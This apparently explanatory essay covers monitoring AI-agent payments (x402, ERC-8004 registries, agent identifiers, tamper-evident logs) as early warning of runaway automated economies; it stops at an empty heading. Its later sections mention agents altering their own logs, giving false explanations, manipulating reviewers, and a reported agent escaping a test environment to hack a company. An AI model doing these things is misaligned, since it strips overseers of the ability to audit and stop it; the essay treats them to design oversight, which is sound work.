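# Monitoring transactions between AI agents as an early warning of runaway automated economies

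## AI agents that trade with one another, and how such trade could escape oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling services or making payments, with limited supervision. Software companies now offer payment systems that agents can use directly, so an agent can buy data, computing time or another program's work while its owner is doing something else. An exchange of money, goods or services with AI agents acting on both sides is an agent-to-agent transaction. Some researchers expect these transactions to grow into a separate economic layer that runs faster than people can follow, and have proposed monitoring them for signs that the layer is escaping human oversight. Nobody has yet seen an automated economy run away, so the case for an early warning rests on theory, the first measurements of agent payments, and older markets where software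 already trades with software.

A program can take part in this economy if it can spend money, however simple it is. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) excludes a chatbot that only explains a risk report, but would include a simple script that can move money out of a wallet. In the trade Gong describes, one agent buys market data from another, pays a third to analyse it and stores the audit trail with a fourth. Most financial firms were far from this in 2024. A survey that year by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Gong cites, found that 75 percent of UK financial firms already used AI and that 55 percent of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

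### One purchase, step by step

x402 is a protocol by which software pays for a web resource with a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", in the protocol that web browsers and servers use to talk to each other. Suppose a research agent needs a dataset that a server sells for two cents. Coinbase's *How it works*, the current documentation from the US cryptocurrency exchange, divides the purchase into nine steps, and the older and more technical Coinbase's *How x402 Works* has eleven. They come down to six.

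1. The agent's software sends an ordinary web request for the dataset.
2. The server replies with code 402 and attaches the price, the payee and the forms of payment it accepts.
3. The agent's software writes a payment message, signs it with the key to the agent's wallet, and sends the request again with the signed message attached.
4. The server relays the message to a facilitator, a service that checks whether the payment is valid. If it is, the server prepares the dataset.
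5. The server instructs the facilitator to settle. The facilitator broadcasts the transfer to a blockchain and waits for confirmation. This completed transfer of money from payer to payee is the settlement.
6. The server delivers the dataset, along with the details of the settlement.

The facilitator is optional, since a server can check payments and submit them to the blockchain itself. According to Cloudflare's documentation of the protocol, a facilitator does not hold the money. The buyer consents to the payment by signing in step three. In the version that Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* describes, the signature authorises a single transfer of a specific amount and gives no standing approval. Under other arrangements, a seller can get authorisation for a maximum and charge only for what the buyer used, or collect many signed payments and settle them together. Circle runs a batching service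 because payments below one cent would otherwise not be worth settling. Batching makes transactions harder to count, because one transfer on the blockchain may represent a great many purchases.

None of the six steps needs a person. Where a shopper would press a button on an online checkout page, x402 needs a signature, which a program holding the key can supply. Cloudflare lists a human-operated app, an AI agent and a programmatic service as equally good clients, and none of them needs an account or a login. People fund the wallet beforehand, give the agent its goal and perhaps set a spending limit, and someone may read the records afterwards. The seller's side can also run unattended, but the sale is strictly an agent-to-agent transaction only if the seller uses an AI agent too. How much of the recorded x402 traffic is real trade is a separate question.

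### What would count as running away

A runaway automated economy is a hypothetical economy of AI agents whose activity grows or persists in ways that the people responsible for it can no longer understand, correct or stop. This definition doesn't depend on size. Even a small economy could be runaway if its agents kept paying each other for work long after everyone had lost track of why. A very large agent market would not be runaway if the people responsible for it could explain what it was doing and switch parts of it off.

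People could lose control of trade between agents quickly or slowly. The fast form is a cascade in which one agent's action triggers actions by others, which trigger more, and the damage is done before anyone can react. In the slow form, people gradually supply less of the demand, make fewer of the decisions and check less of the output, until agents are mostly filling orders from other agents. A well-documented event in finance resembles the fast form, but the case for the slow form so far rests on argument.

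### The fast form: 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the event trade by trade in *The Flash Crash*, and on the LSE business blog they call it the first market crash of the era of automated trading. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together and released their findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Their summary, reprinted in edited form in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), describes the events almost second by second.

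Traders were already nervous about European debt, and the value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55 percent since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as much, when it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time.

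High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, absorbed much of the early selling. But they avoid holding much, and they soon began to sell as well, largely to each other. This raised trading volume, which made the fund's algorithm sell faster because its target was a fixed share of volume. The two kinds of software ended up in a loop, though neither had information about the other. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell about 3 percent. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The regulators describe this as a "hot-potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7 percent during those 14 seconds.

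At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and buyers came back. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, the market reopened at 1056.75 and climbed more than 40 points in the next three minutes, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

Trading in individual shares was disrupted more severely. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had built automatic pauses into their systems, and the fall in the E-mini triggered these at about 2:45. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or bad data. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and others stopped trading. With so few of these firms still active, some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at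 least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. Most shares had returned to sensible prices by about 3:00, and the E-mini had nearly regained its earlier level by 3:08.

Regulators who investigated the 2010 Flash Crash warn that high volume is not a reliable sign of a healthy market, because volume was enormous in the worst seconds, when almost nobody wanted to own the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had account-level records for that day and the three days before it, found that high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling in response to price did not change during the crash. These traders also could not have absorbed the sale, since the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries in the data never exceeded 6,000 contracts, and 75,000 were for sale. A monitor that checked the fastest traders one at a time for odd behaviour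 would probably have found none, because the trouble came from the combined effect of the programs' ordinary behaviour.

These algorithms were not AI agents in today's sense. The fund's program could not interpret a goal, look for a different counterparty or detect that it was driving down the price. So the crash is evidence about speed and feedback between automated traders, but offers little evidence about what more capable software would do. The comparison may also make agent markets look easier to control than they are. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could pause it all at once. x402 payments run over several blockchains and through competing facilitators, and no single operator can pause them all.

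### The slow form: the Hollow Economy

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), makes the fullest argument for a slow loss of control. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying that an agent did the right thing depends on human time and experience and hardly falls. The paper compares the two costs to sort tasks into four zones.

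| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As the cost of automation drops, more work moves into the top row, and the economists expect a growing share of it to fall on the right. At a hypothetical firm, agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and staff can check 100 of them, or 10 percent. A year later, the agents complete 10,000 and the staff, working harder, check 120, or 1.2 percent.

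Catalini and colleagues argue that leaving agents' work unchecked often won't hurt the firm that does it, so the firm may have little reason to stop. Deploying unverified agents brings the firm an immediate gain, while the harm from output that meets the target but misses the intention falls partly on others. Meanwhile, the supply of competent checkers shrinks. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and firms automate junior work first. Senior staff write down what they know, and that becomes training data for their replacements. If firms use AI to check AI and both systems have the same blind spots, the check mostly adds unwarranted confidence. The three economists call the end point a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while human control over it and its real usefulness to people decline.

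The junior-staff problem comes closest to having data behind it. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-workers that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to others, mainly where firms used AI to replace work rather than assist it. This is consistent with the argument, but it does not show that firms have become worse at checking, and the study was not about agents trading with each other. The rest is a model that depends on the assumption that verification stays tied to human hours. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this could change, for example through tools that compress an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, or simulated practice that trains new experts faster. They also discuss a sceptical estimate by Daron Acemoglu, who put the productivity gain from AI at no more than 0.66 percent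 over ten years, and at less than 0.53 percent after allowing for tasks that resist automation because they depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. If that held, the runaway risk zone would fill slowly, but Acemoglu first published the estimate in 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since then.

People might stop supplying decisions and demand, as well as checking. Decisions go first, in a sense, since x402 already lets a program give the consent that a buyer used to give. The change in demand is less obvious. Gong points out that a research agent may determine that it needs another dataset, or a compliance agent that it needs a sanctions check, and then buy it. Each chain of purchases still traces back to a person or institution, but the longer the chain, the less their wishes explain any particular payment in it.

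A monitor that counts transactions would struggle to detect a Hollow Economy, because the counts there look very good. Catalini and colleagues make a related point about digital platforms, where agents can inflate apparent activity at no cost. They suggest valuing a platform by its verified scale, N_V = ρN, where N is the apparent activity and ρ is the fraction of it that is verified. N is easy to read from a ledger, but no payment record contains ρ, which would reveal the drift.

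### Sandboxes and their walls

How much harm either form could do depends on how closely the agents' markets connect to everyone else's. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. A sandbox can be built intentionally, for safe experiments for instance, or it can emerge as people adopt agents. An unplanned, fully permeable sandbox is the same as AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

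The paper gives the example of two people's assistants trying to book the same holiday flat. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that only agents use, which the first can spend on similar concessions later. If that currency collapsed, the damage would stay largely among the assistants, as long as nobody could freely convert it into dollars. x402 is much less separate from the human economy. Its most common means of payment is USDC, a dollar stablecoin, so a loss inside an agent market is a loss of something very close to ordinary money.

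Tomašev and colleagues expect agent economies to be unplanned and highly permeable unless somebody changes course, and they cite the flash crash as a warning of what could then spill over. Permeability is hard to prevent because it results from the choices of many firms, and a firm that isolates its own agents still cannot isolate the whole market. Complete isolation would not be desirable either. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, describes this as the "leakage problem": agent markets are valuable because they affect the real world, but every channel for those effects can also let harm out. Human review at each channel may not solve the problem, since a capable system could manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests.

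### Which signals to watch

*Distributional AGI Safety* also makes the most definite proposal for monitoring agent transactions. The main risk it describes is that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that buy and borrow each other's skills, which no test of a single model would reveal. The DeepMind researchers therefore propose monitoring the network and fitting it with circuit breakers, rules that automatically slow or halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. They name three quantities to measure: rapid increases in the frequency of transactions between agents, an unusual concentration of resources in one group of agents, and the rate at which new tools appear in the network.

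Transaction frequency is the easiest measure to collect and the one that best matches the flash crash, when a burst of trading between algorithms came just before the lowest price. But it would also jump if a popular service cut its prices, or if sellers switched from batches to single payments. Concentration of resources is harder to measure because one operator (the person or organisation that controls one or more agents or wallets) can run thousands of wallets that look unrelated. A successful company would also trigger this warning. The rate of new tools tracks what agents can do rather than what they spend, but it would mean little until people agreed on how to tell a new tool from a renamed old one.

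The paper lists further triggers for a danger it calls runaway intelligence, in which each rise in the network's collective ability speeds up the next. These include the rate at which one agent creates others and a sudden jump in success on benchmark tasks. A runaway economy could happen without any of this, just as the 2010 crash happened without the trading algorithms learning anything during it.

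This is a sensible first list of things to measure, but it leans heavily towards the fast form. "Rapid", "sudden" and "anomalous" describe jumps, and a Hollow Economy might grow by a steady few percent a month without any. Tomašev and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that general capability may emerge continuously, in which case monitors would have to follow trends as well as thresholds. None of the three signals for the circuit breakers measures what people are still doing. The signals also lack numbers for how rapid an increase or how large a concentration would count.

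Those missing numbers are much of what separates a measurement from an early warning. An early warning needs an indicator that someone can read, a threshold chosen beforehand at which the reading becomes an alarm, a lead time between the alarm and the harm, and someone or something able to act within that time. The safeguard that stopped trading in the E-mini had all four. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, the exchange's computer tested whether a run of stop orders, which are triggered automatically when a price reaches a set level, would move the price more than six index points in either direction. If so, it paused trading before executing them. The lead time was only a fraction of a second, but that was enough because the same computer raised the alarm and acted on it. People at the trading firms had to decide for themselves what was happening, which took about a quarter of an hour.

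## Identifying the agents behind a transaction

All three signals the DeepMind researchers proposed measure something about agents, so a monitor first has to know which transactions involve agents. Payment records rarely show this. x402 treats an AI agent and a person's app as the same kind of client, and a bank transfer carries the account holder's name whether a person or a program ordered it. An agent identifier, which is a mark attached to an agent's actions, would fill this gap by showing that an agent is involved and, in stronger forms, which agent it is and whose it is.

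Three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI develop the idea of identifying agents. The earliest, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), presents identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

### Three design choices and a card

Designers first have to decide which outputs carry the identifier. Agents produce text, images, phone calls and requests to other software. A request can carry the identifier in a header, a line of information sent ahead of the content. Payments are among the easier cases because they are already requests. An image could carry a watermark or a metadata label, but a hostile user may be able to remove either. Designers can also limit the identifier to outputs that matter, such as purchases, or requests for computing power above a certain amount.

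They also have to decide who can see the identifier. For a financial transaction, Chan and colleagues list as possible viewers any combination of the bank, the other party and the company that provides the software interface to the bank. Other agents may need to see it too. An identifier that only the seller can read would help the seller but not anyone monitoring the whole market.

An identifier can show only that an AI agent took part in a transaction, or it can show which agent did. The first kind is enough for statistics on how much agents do in a risky sector, but anyone investigating an incident needs the second.

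People can use an agent's identifier to look up its "agent card", which holds further information. The card describes the underlying AI system, including test results and earlier incidents. It also describes the particular agent: its goal, its tools and permissions, whether a user or another agent created it, and how easily people can oversee it. The card can also name the user, the developers and the company that supplies the computing power. If a regulator received reports of an agent running financial scams, it could use the identifier on the transactions to find the agent's card, then ask the deployer (the company that runs the agent for its users) to investigate the agent or shut it down.

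A card's usefulness depends on the information in it, which takes work to keep current. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's official description.

### From a label to a responsible owner

*IDs for AI Systems* argues for identifying each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with its own history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. The paper compares an instance's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to find the maintenance record of one particular Boeing 747. Existing identifiers don't identify instances in this way. A website's access token identifies a user or device at that website, and it can't be used to follow an agent to another site.

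Agents can also create other agents, which an ID for the first agent alone would not identify. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest linking each new agent's ID to the agent that created it. They imagine a user who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different deployers, and each presents its ID to the telephone company, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police could probably find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. A user could also break the links by choosing a deployer that issues no IDs, or by copying one agent's inputs into a new agent by hand.

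An agent is not a legal person, so at some point an investigator needs the name of the person or company behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to the way licence plates and registries connect cars to drivers. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when the law requires, much as internet providers do with their subscribers' details.

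The same paper proposes certificates, which are checkable claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has authorised. Issuers need a way to revoke certificates, because a claim that was true when the agent started may be false a month later. The paper leaves open exactly when issuers should revoke certificates and who the issuers should be. The history of website certification is discouraging. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and one study that Chan and colleagues cite found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

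### What a bank would see

Suppose a furniture company's agent needs a forecast of shipping costs and pays a consultancy's analyst agent $40 to produce it. The analyst agent then buys port data from a data firm's agent for $6. For simplicity, assume all three firms have accounts at the same bank.

| Identifier | What the bank sees | What the bank can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The furniture company paid the consultancy $40, and the consultancy paid the data firm $6 | Check the firms as it would any customer |
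| Generic "agent" flag | The same two payments, each marked as involving an agent | Count agent payments and add up their value |
| Unique identifier bound to a legal owner | The furniture company's agent F-12 paid the consultancy's agent C-7, and C-7 paid the data firm's agent D-3 | Follow C-7 from payment to payment, block it alone, and contact the consultancy |

The bank knows its customers' names even in the top row. What it can't see is that no person took part in either purchase.

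Suppose the analyst agent malfunctions and buys the same port data 10,000 times. With the generic flag, the bank would see a jump in agent payments from the consultancy, but it couldn't tell whether they came from one faulty agent or 10,000 healthy ones. It might have to freeze the whole account, including the money for salaries. With the unique identifier, the bank could see at once that C-7 had made all the extra payments.

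But even the bottom row does not show that the $40 payment led to the $6 payment. *IDs for AI Systems* links an agent to the sub-agents it creates, but F-12 did not create the analyst agent, which another company built and rents out. To connect the payments, the bank would need either a job reference number attached to both or the firms' own activity logs. Connecting them would be even harder if the firms used three different banks. If the agents paid in stablecoins, anyone could look up both payments on the blockchain, but would see only transfers between wallet addresses.

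### "Know your agent"

"Know your customer" rules require financial firms to verify who their customers are. "Know your agent" would extend this idea to software by having firms check which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. As of June 2026, the means of doing this had not kept pace with interest in agents, according to *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS.

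Several organisations have started work since then. In August, Hong Kong was beginning to test ways of identifying agents that act for bank customers (PYMNTS, *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows*, 2026). In September, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, warned that "know your agent" would be the industry's next compliance challenge (Gordon, *‘Know your agent’*, 2026). The same week, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were reported to be planning to make their schemes work together (PYMNTS, *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework*, 2026). By November, Visa, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, and the business-payments companies BILL and Billtrust were running pilots (Daly, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, 2026). The plan for a common framework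 matters most for monitoring, because a monitor can't add up payments across networks that identify agents in incompatible ways.

The card networks also have their own credentials. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved shopping agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature to tell the agent from other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token that replaces the card number and works only within limits the cardholder has agreed to.

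Signed payment mandates record what the person authorised. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a shopper who is present signs the exact contents of the basket. A shopper who wants the agent to buy later, unattended, signs an instruction with conditions such as a maximum price. A further mandate shows the card network and the card issuer that an agent took part, and whether the person was present. For monitoring the slow form of runaway, the record of whether the person was present could be more useful than the agent's name, because it would show how often people still approve purchases themselves.

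These schemes mostly start from a customer with a card or bank account, whom some institution has already checked. When agents pay each other in stablecoins, there may be no such institution.

### ERC-8004 and its empty registrations

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, launched on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The Reputation Registry collects feedback from clients, and the Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. An agent's entry can specify the wallet that receives its payments, and the owner can change this wallet only with a signature that proves control of the new one.

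These identities belong to wallets, and registration does not require a legal name. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else, along with the agent's record.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out the first study of the system across several blockchains. They collected every identity and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026, along with the linked files and related x402 payments. They found 173,473 registrations.

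| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No pointer to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

The researchers conclude that most registrations are placeholders, though the number depends on the definition. About a quarter of all entries have no pointer to a file, so they show only that someone registered them. Only about 12,000, or 7 percent, have both a valid file and a declared service. Counting every registration as a working agent could therefore overstate the number of working agents by a factor of 14.

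The 7 percent figure is also an imprecise count of working agents. The study's abstract describes these services as "live", but the classification requires only that the file declares one. But an agent that only buys things has no service to declare, so some of the other 93 percent may be working agents too.

The registry is also a poor guide to who runs the agents. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 registrations, nearly half the total. Sometimes a few operators may run thousands of agents each, but Xiong and colleagues point out that a platform can register agents in bulk without operating them. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. The descriptions are repetitive too. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, 77 percent shared one of 50 texts.

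The Reputation Registry might have helped people tell real agents from empty entries, but it has a worse problem, which is that owners can rate their own agents. Its only rule against self-promotion forbids this, but an owner can get around the rule by opening another wallet. To look for such cases, the researchers traced the source of the first funds in each reviewer's wallet and grouped reviewers who shared a source. A shared source is circumstantial evidence, but the reviewers in the largest groups also rated one agent after another with the same scores and templates. After the researchers removed the flagged feedback, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left.

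Faking a reputation is also very cheap. One top rating, which costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, is enough to lift the typical agent's score above 90 out of 100. At least 98.7 percent of feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether a registered agent is live. They also recommend limiting the influence of each person or company behind the wallets, rather than the influence of each wallet.

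### Agents that do not identify themselves

ERC-8004 has thousands of identities without agents. Shopping websites have the opposite problem of agents that don't identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and browse and buy products. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers (the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026) and had refused to stop when asked (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026).

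A district judge sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and temporarily barred the assistant. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It based its decision on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the customer's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, so the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

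This ruling covers only a federal and a Californian law against computer intrusion, at a preliminary stage, and does not establish that agents may stay anonymous. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose company contacts the website directly. Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service, but websites have lost, at least for now, what looked like their strongest legal means of making agents like Comet identify themselves.

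Purchases made by Comet are hard for a monitor to trace to an agent, even though its users have nothing to hide. They come from the customer's own browser and account, so without some further signal they would be recorded as human purchases. *Visibility into AI Agents* anticipated this problem in 2024. An agent can avoid interfaces built for software, where it might have to present an identifier, by using the ordinary website. Chan and colleagues suggested better tests for telling people from software, or proof of human identity for risky actions, but recognised that agents might forge or steal identity documents.

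Another approach is to give agents a reason to identify themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "agent channels", separate entrances to a website that would be faster and have higher limits than the human one. Agents that used them would be easier to count and could be required to show an ID. But the paper warned in 2025 that there might be little time to get agents to use these channels, because the incentive was strongest while agents still struggled with websites designed for people. At least one agent, Comet, already shops on those websites.

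Identifiers are harder to attach to agents that people run themselves. A deployer can attach them because it sees everything its agents send and receive, but someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware has no deployer. In 2024 Chan and colleagues argued that deployers probably covered a substantial share of agents, since the most capable models were available only through them, but downloadable models have improved greatly since then. Cloud companies could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to prove that they use identifiers, though this would miss small operations. For people willing to identify their agents, *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues security certificates to websites.

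Binding identifiers to legal persons would make it harder for one operator to pose as thousands, because a new legal identity usually costs more than a new wallet, which is almost free. It wouldn't stop people from lending their IDs or from using a valid ID to buy something for somebody else. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults who buy alcohol for minors.

All of these schemes also depend on cryptography. *IDs for AI Systems* describes three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in a trusted issuer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. An encrypted connection protects against the first, the issuer's digital signature against the second, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each output against the third. If an attacker steals a key, though, the attacker's agent can trade under someone else's name, and a monitor would blame the wrong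 owner. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore advises against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. A flaw in the signature method itself would be much worse, because forged and genuine IDs would become indistinguishable everywhere at once. x402 payments would also be at risk, since the buyer's consent is a signature too. Even a secure signature proves only that someone or something with the key approved the message, which could be a person or a different agent with access to the same wallet.

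### Refusing unidentified agents

Merchants and banks could pressure operators by turning away unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial institutions could accept only agents with identifiers from trusted deployers. *IDs for AI Systems* more cautiously recommends slowing down agents without IDs but still serving them, and reserving strict requirements for cases such as large financial transactions.

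The caution is reasonable, because a blanket refusal would push people towards a few approved deployers, which could then collect far more data than they need. It could also deny service to someone whose agent works well but runs on a home computer. But the large-transaction rule has a weakness in agent markets, because x402 purchases often cost a few cents. A runaway loop could consist entirely of payments too small to trigger the requirement. A rule that also counted an agent's total spending could cover such a loop, but a bank can't calculate that total for an agent it hasn't identified.

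Refusal also works only against agents that the merchant or bank can recognise. Stricter rules give operators more reason to make their agents look like people. Payment companies are in a better position than shops because they issue the credentials and can decline any payment without one. But as long as ordinary cards work online, an agent can enter its owner's card number on a normal checkout page.

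## Recording agent activity and bringing the records together

A monitor can use an identifier to see whose agent made a payment, but somebody still has to check the payment or store a record of it. Chan and colleagues treat these as separate jobs in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Real-time monitoring checks behaviour as it happens and flags or blocks anything that looks wrong. An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, kept for later investigation. The company that runs an agent can check each action without keeping a record. In 2024, some cloud companies already sold language models to businesses with live checks for abuse but no lasting logs. Google's service kept logs for 72 hours.

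### Watching agents live

A live monitor has to work in real time, so it works best with clear rules. It can check whether an agent has used a forbidden tool, leaked sensitive data or exceeded its spending cap. Chan and colleagues also propose that it flag agents that gain a lot of influence, for example by making very large payments or running many sub-agents. Such influence may be harmless, but it means a fault in the agent would do more damage. The monitor could hold a flagged action until the deployer confirms that the user approved it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud.

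Banks already monitor payments live on a very large scale. One large bank's systems examined more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and customers' digital banking activity, according to a June 2026 consultation report on AI by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial authorities. The bank then added an AI agent that looks for new fraud patterns and drafts detection rules, which staff approve before they take effect. Fraud losses fell by over 20 percent in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, and the FSB partly credits the agent. But the bank was looking for payments that its customers didn't want. In a runaway economy, the payer's agent might intend every payment, so a fraud filter could pass all of them.

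Some behaviour is a problem only when many agents do it. One agent that moves money quickly between investments is usually harmless, but a vast number doing so together could crash a market. Collusion also takes more than one agent. Chan and colleagues suggest using identifiers to track which agents deal with each other, and flagging a group when a measure of its activity passes a threshold. For collusion, the measure could be how closely the sellers' prices move together.

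Measures like these require records of past activity, because a monitor can't tell whether agents made unusually many payments this hour without a baseline for comparison. Hourly totals are enough, and they reveal much less about anyone than records of individual payments would, but nobody can recount them later. Researchers studying the ERC-8004 registries could discount feedback from reviewers who appeared to be coordinated because the blockchains had kept every event. With only daily totals, they couldn't have corrected the inflated numbers.

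### What goes into a log

A log can cover an agent's purchases and other tool use, what it wrote to its memory, its written reasoning, and changes to the agent itself. Both sides of a purchase can keep a log. According to Chan and colleagues, the deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's for understanding the tool's effects. Logs can range from brief summaries or samples to a complete record, which a regulator might require in high-risk settings. More detailed logs cost more to store and analyse, and expose more about the user.

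An agent's actions are better evidence than its explanations. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible account that has no necessary connection with the truth. If a faulty agent buys the same dataset 10,000 times and notes that the client needed fresh data, that explanation may be false even though the payments took place.

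The company that runs a faulty agent also has a motive to tidy up the log after an accident. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different string. Each entry in the log carries the hash of the one before:

h_n = H(h_{n−1} ‖ e_n)

Here e_n is the new entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means the two pieces are joined before hashing. Suppose a log has 10,000 entries and the company alters entry 400 to hide a purchase. The hash of entry 400 changes, so it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 401.

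The company could recompute the remaining 9,600 hashes, which would take a computer less than a second. The chain therefore offers little protection unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent hash. The company could send its newest hash to its bank or auditor every hour. The hash is only 32 bytes with a common method and doesn't disclose the entries. Any later change to the entries it covers would show, because the recomputed hash would no longer match the outsider's copy.

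An agent might also alter its own log. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes how an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The software that writes the log should therefore run somewhere the agent can't reach.

Hashes can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every purchase. Comparing the log with a trading partner's can help reveal these errors. If the seller recorded a sale that is missing from the buyer's log, an investigator knows that one of the logs is wrong.

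### How long to keep it

Some harms appear long after the agent that caused them has stopped running. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff for a company over many years. Its bias might become visible only when someone examines the use of such agents across many companies. A user could also replace one agent with another that has the same instructions and memory, and an investigator would then need the logs of both.

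Detecting the slow form of runaway requires the longest records. If agent payments grew by 3 percent a month, six months of data would show a rise of 19 percent, which could be seasonal. Five years of data would show a nearly sixfold rise. Monthly totals would be enough, so firms could delete the detailed logs much sooner.

A firm can delete the content of log entries and still let an auditor verify the hash chain if it puts only the hash of each entry in the chain and stores the content elsewhere. Each entry should include a random number that the firm deletes with the content. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry by hashing likely guesses until one matched.

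### One purchase, seen by everyone involved

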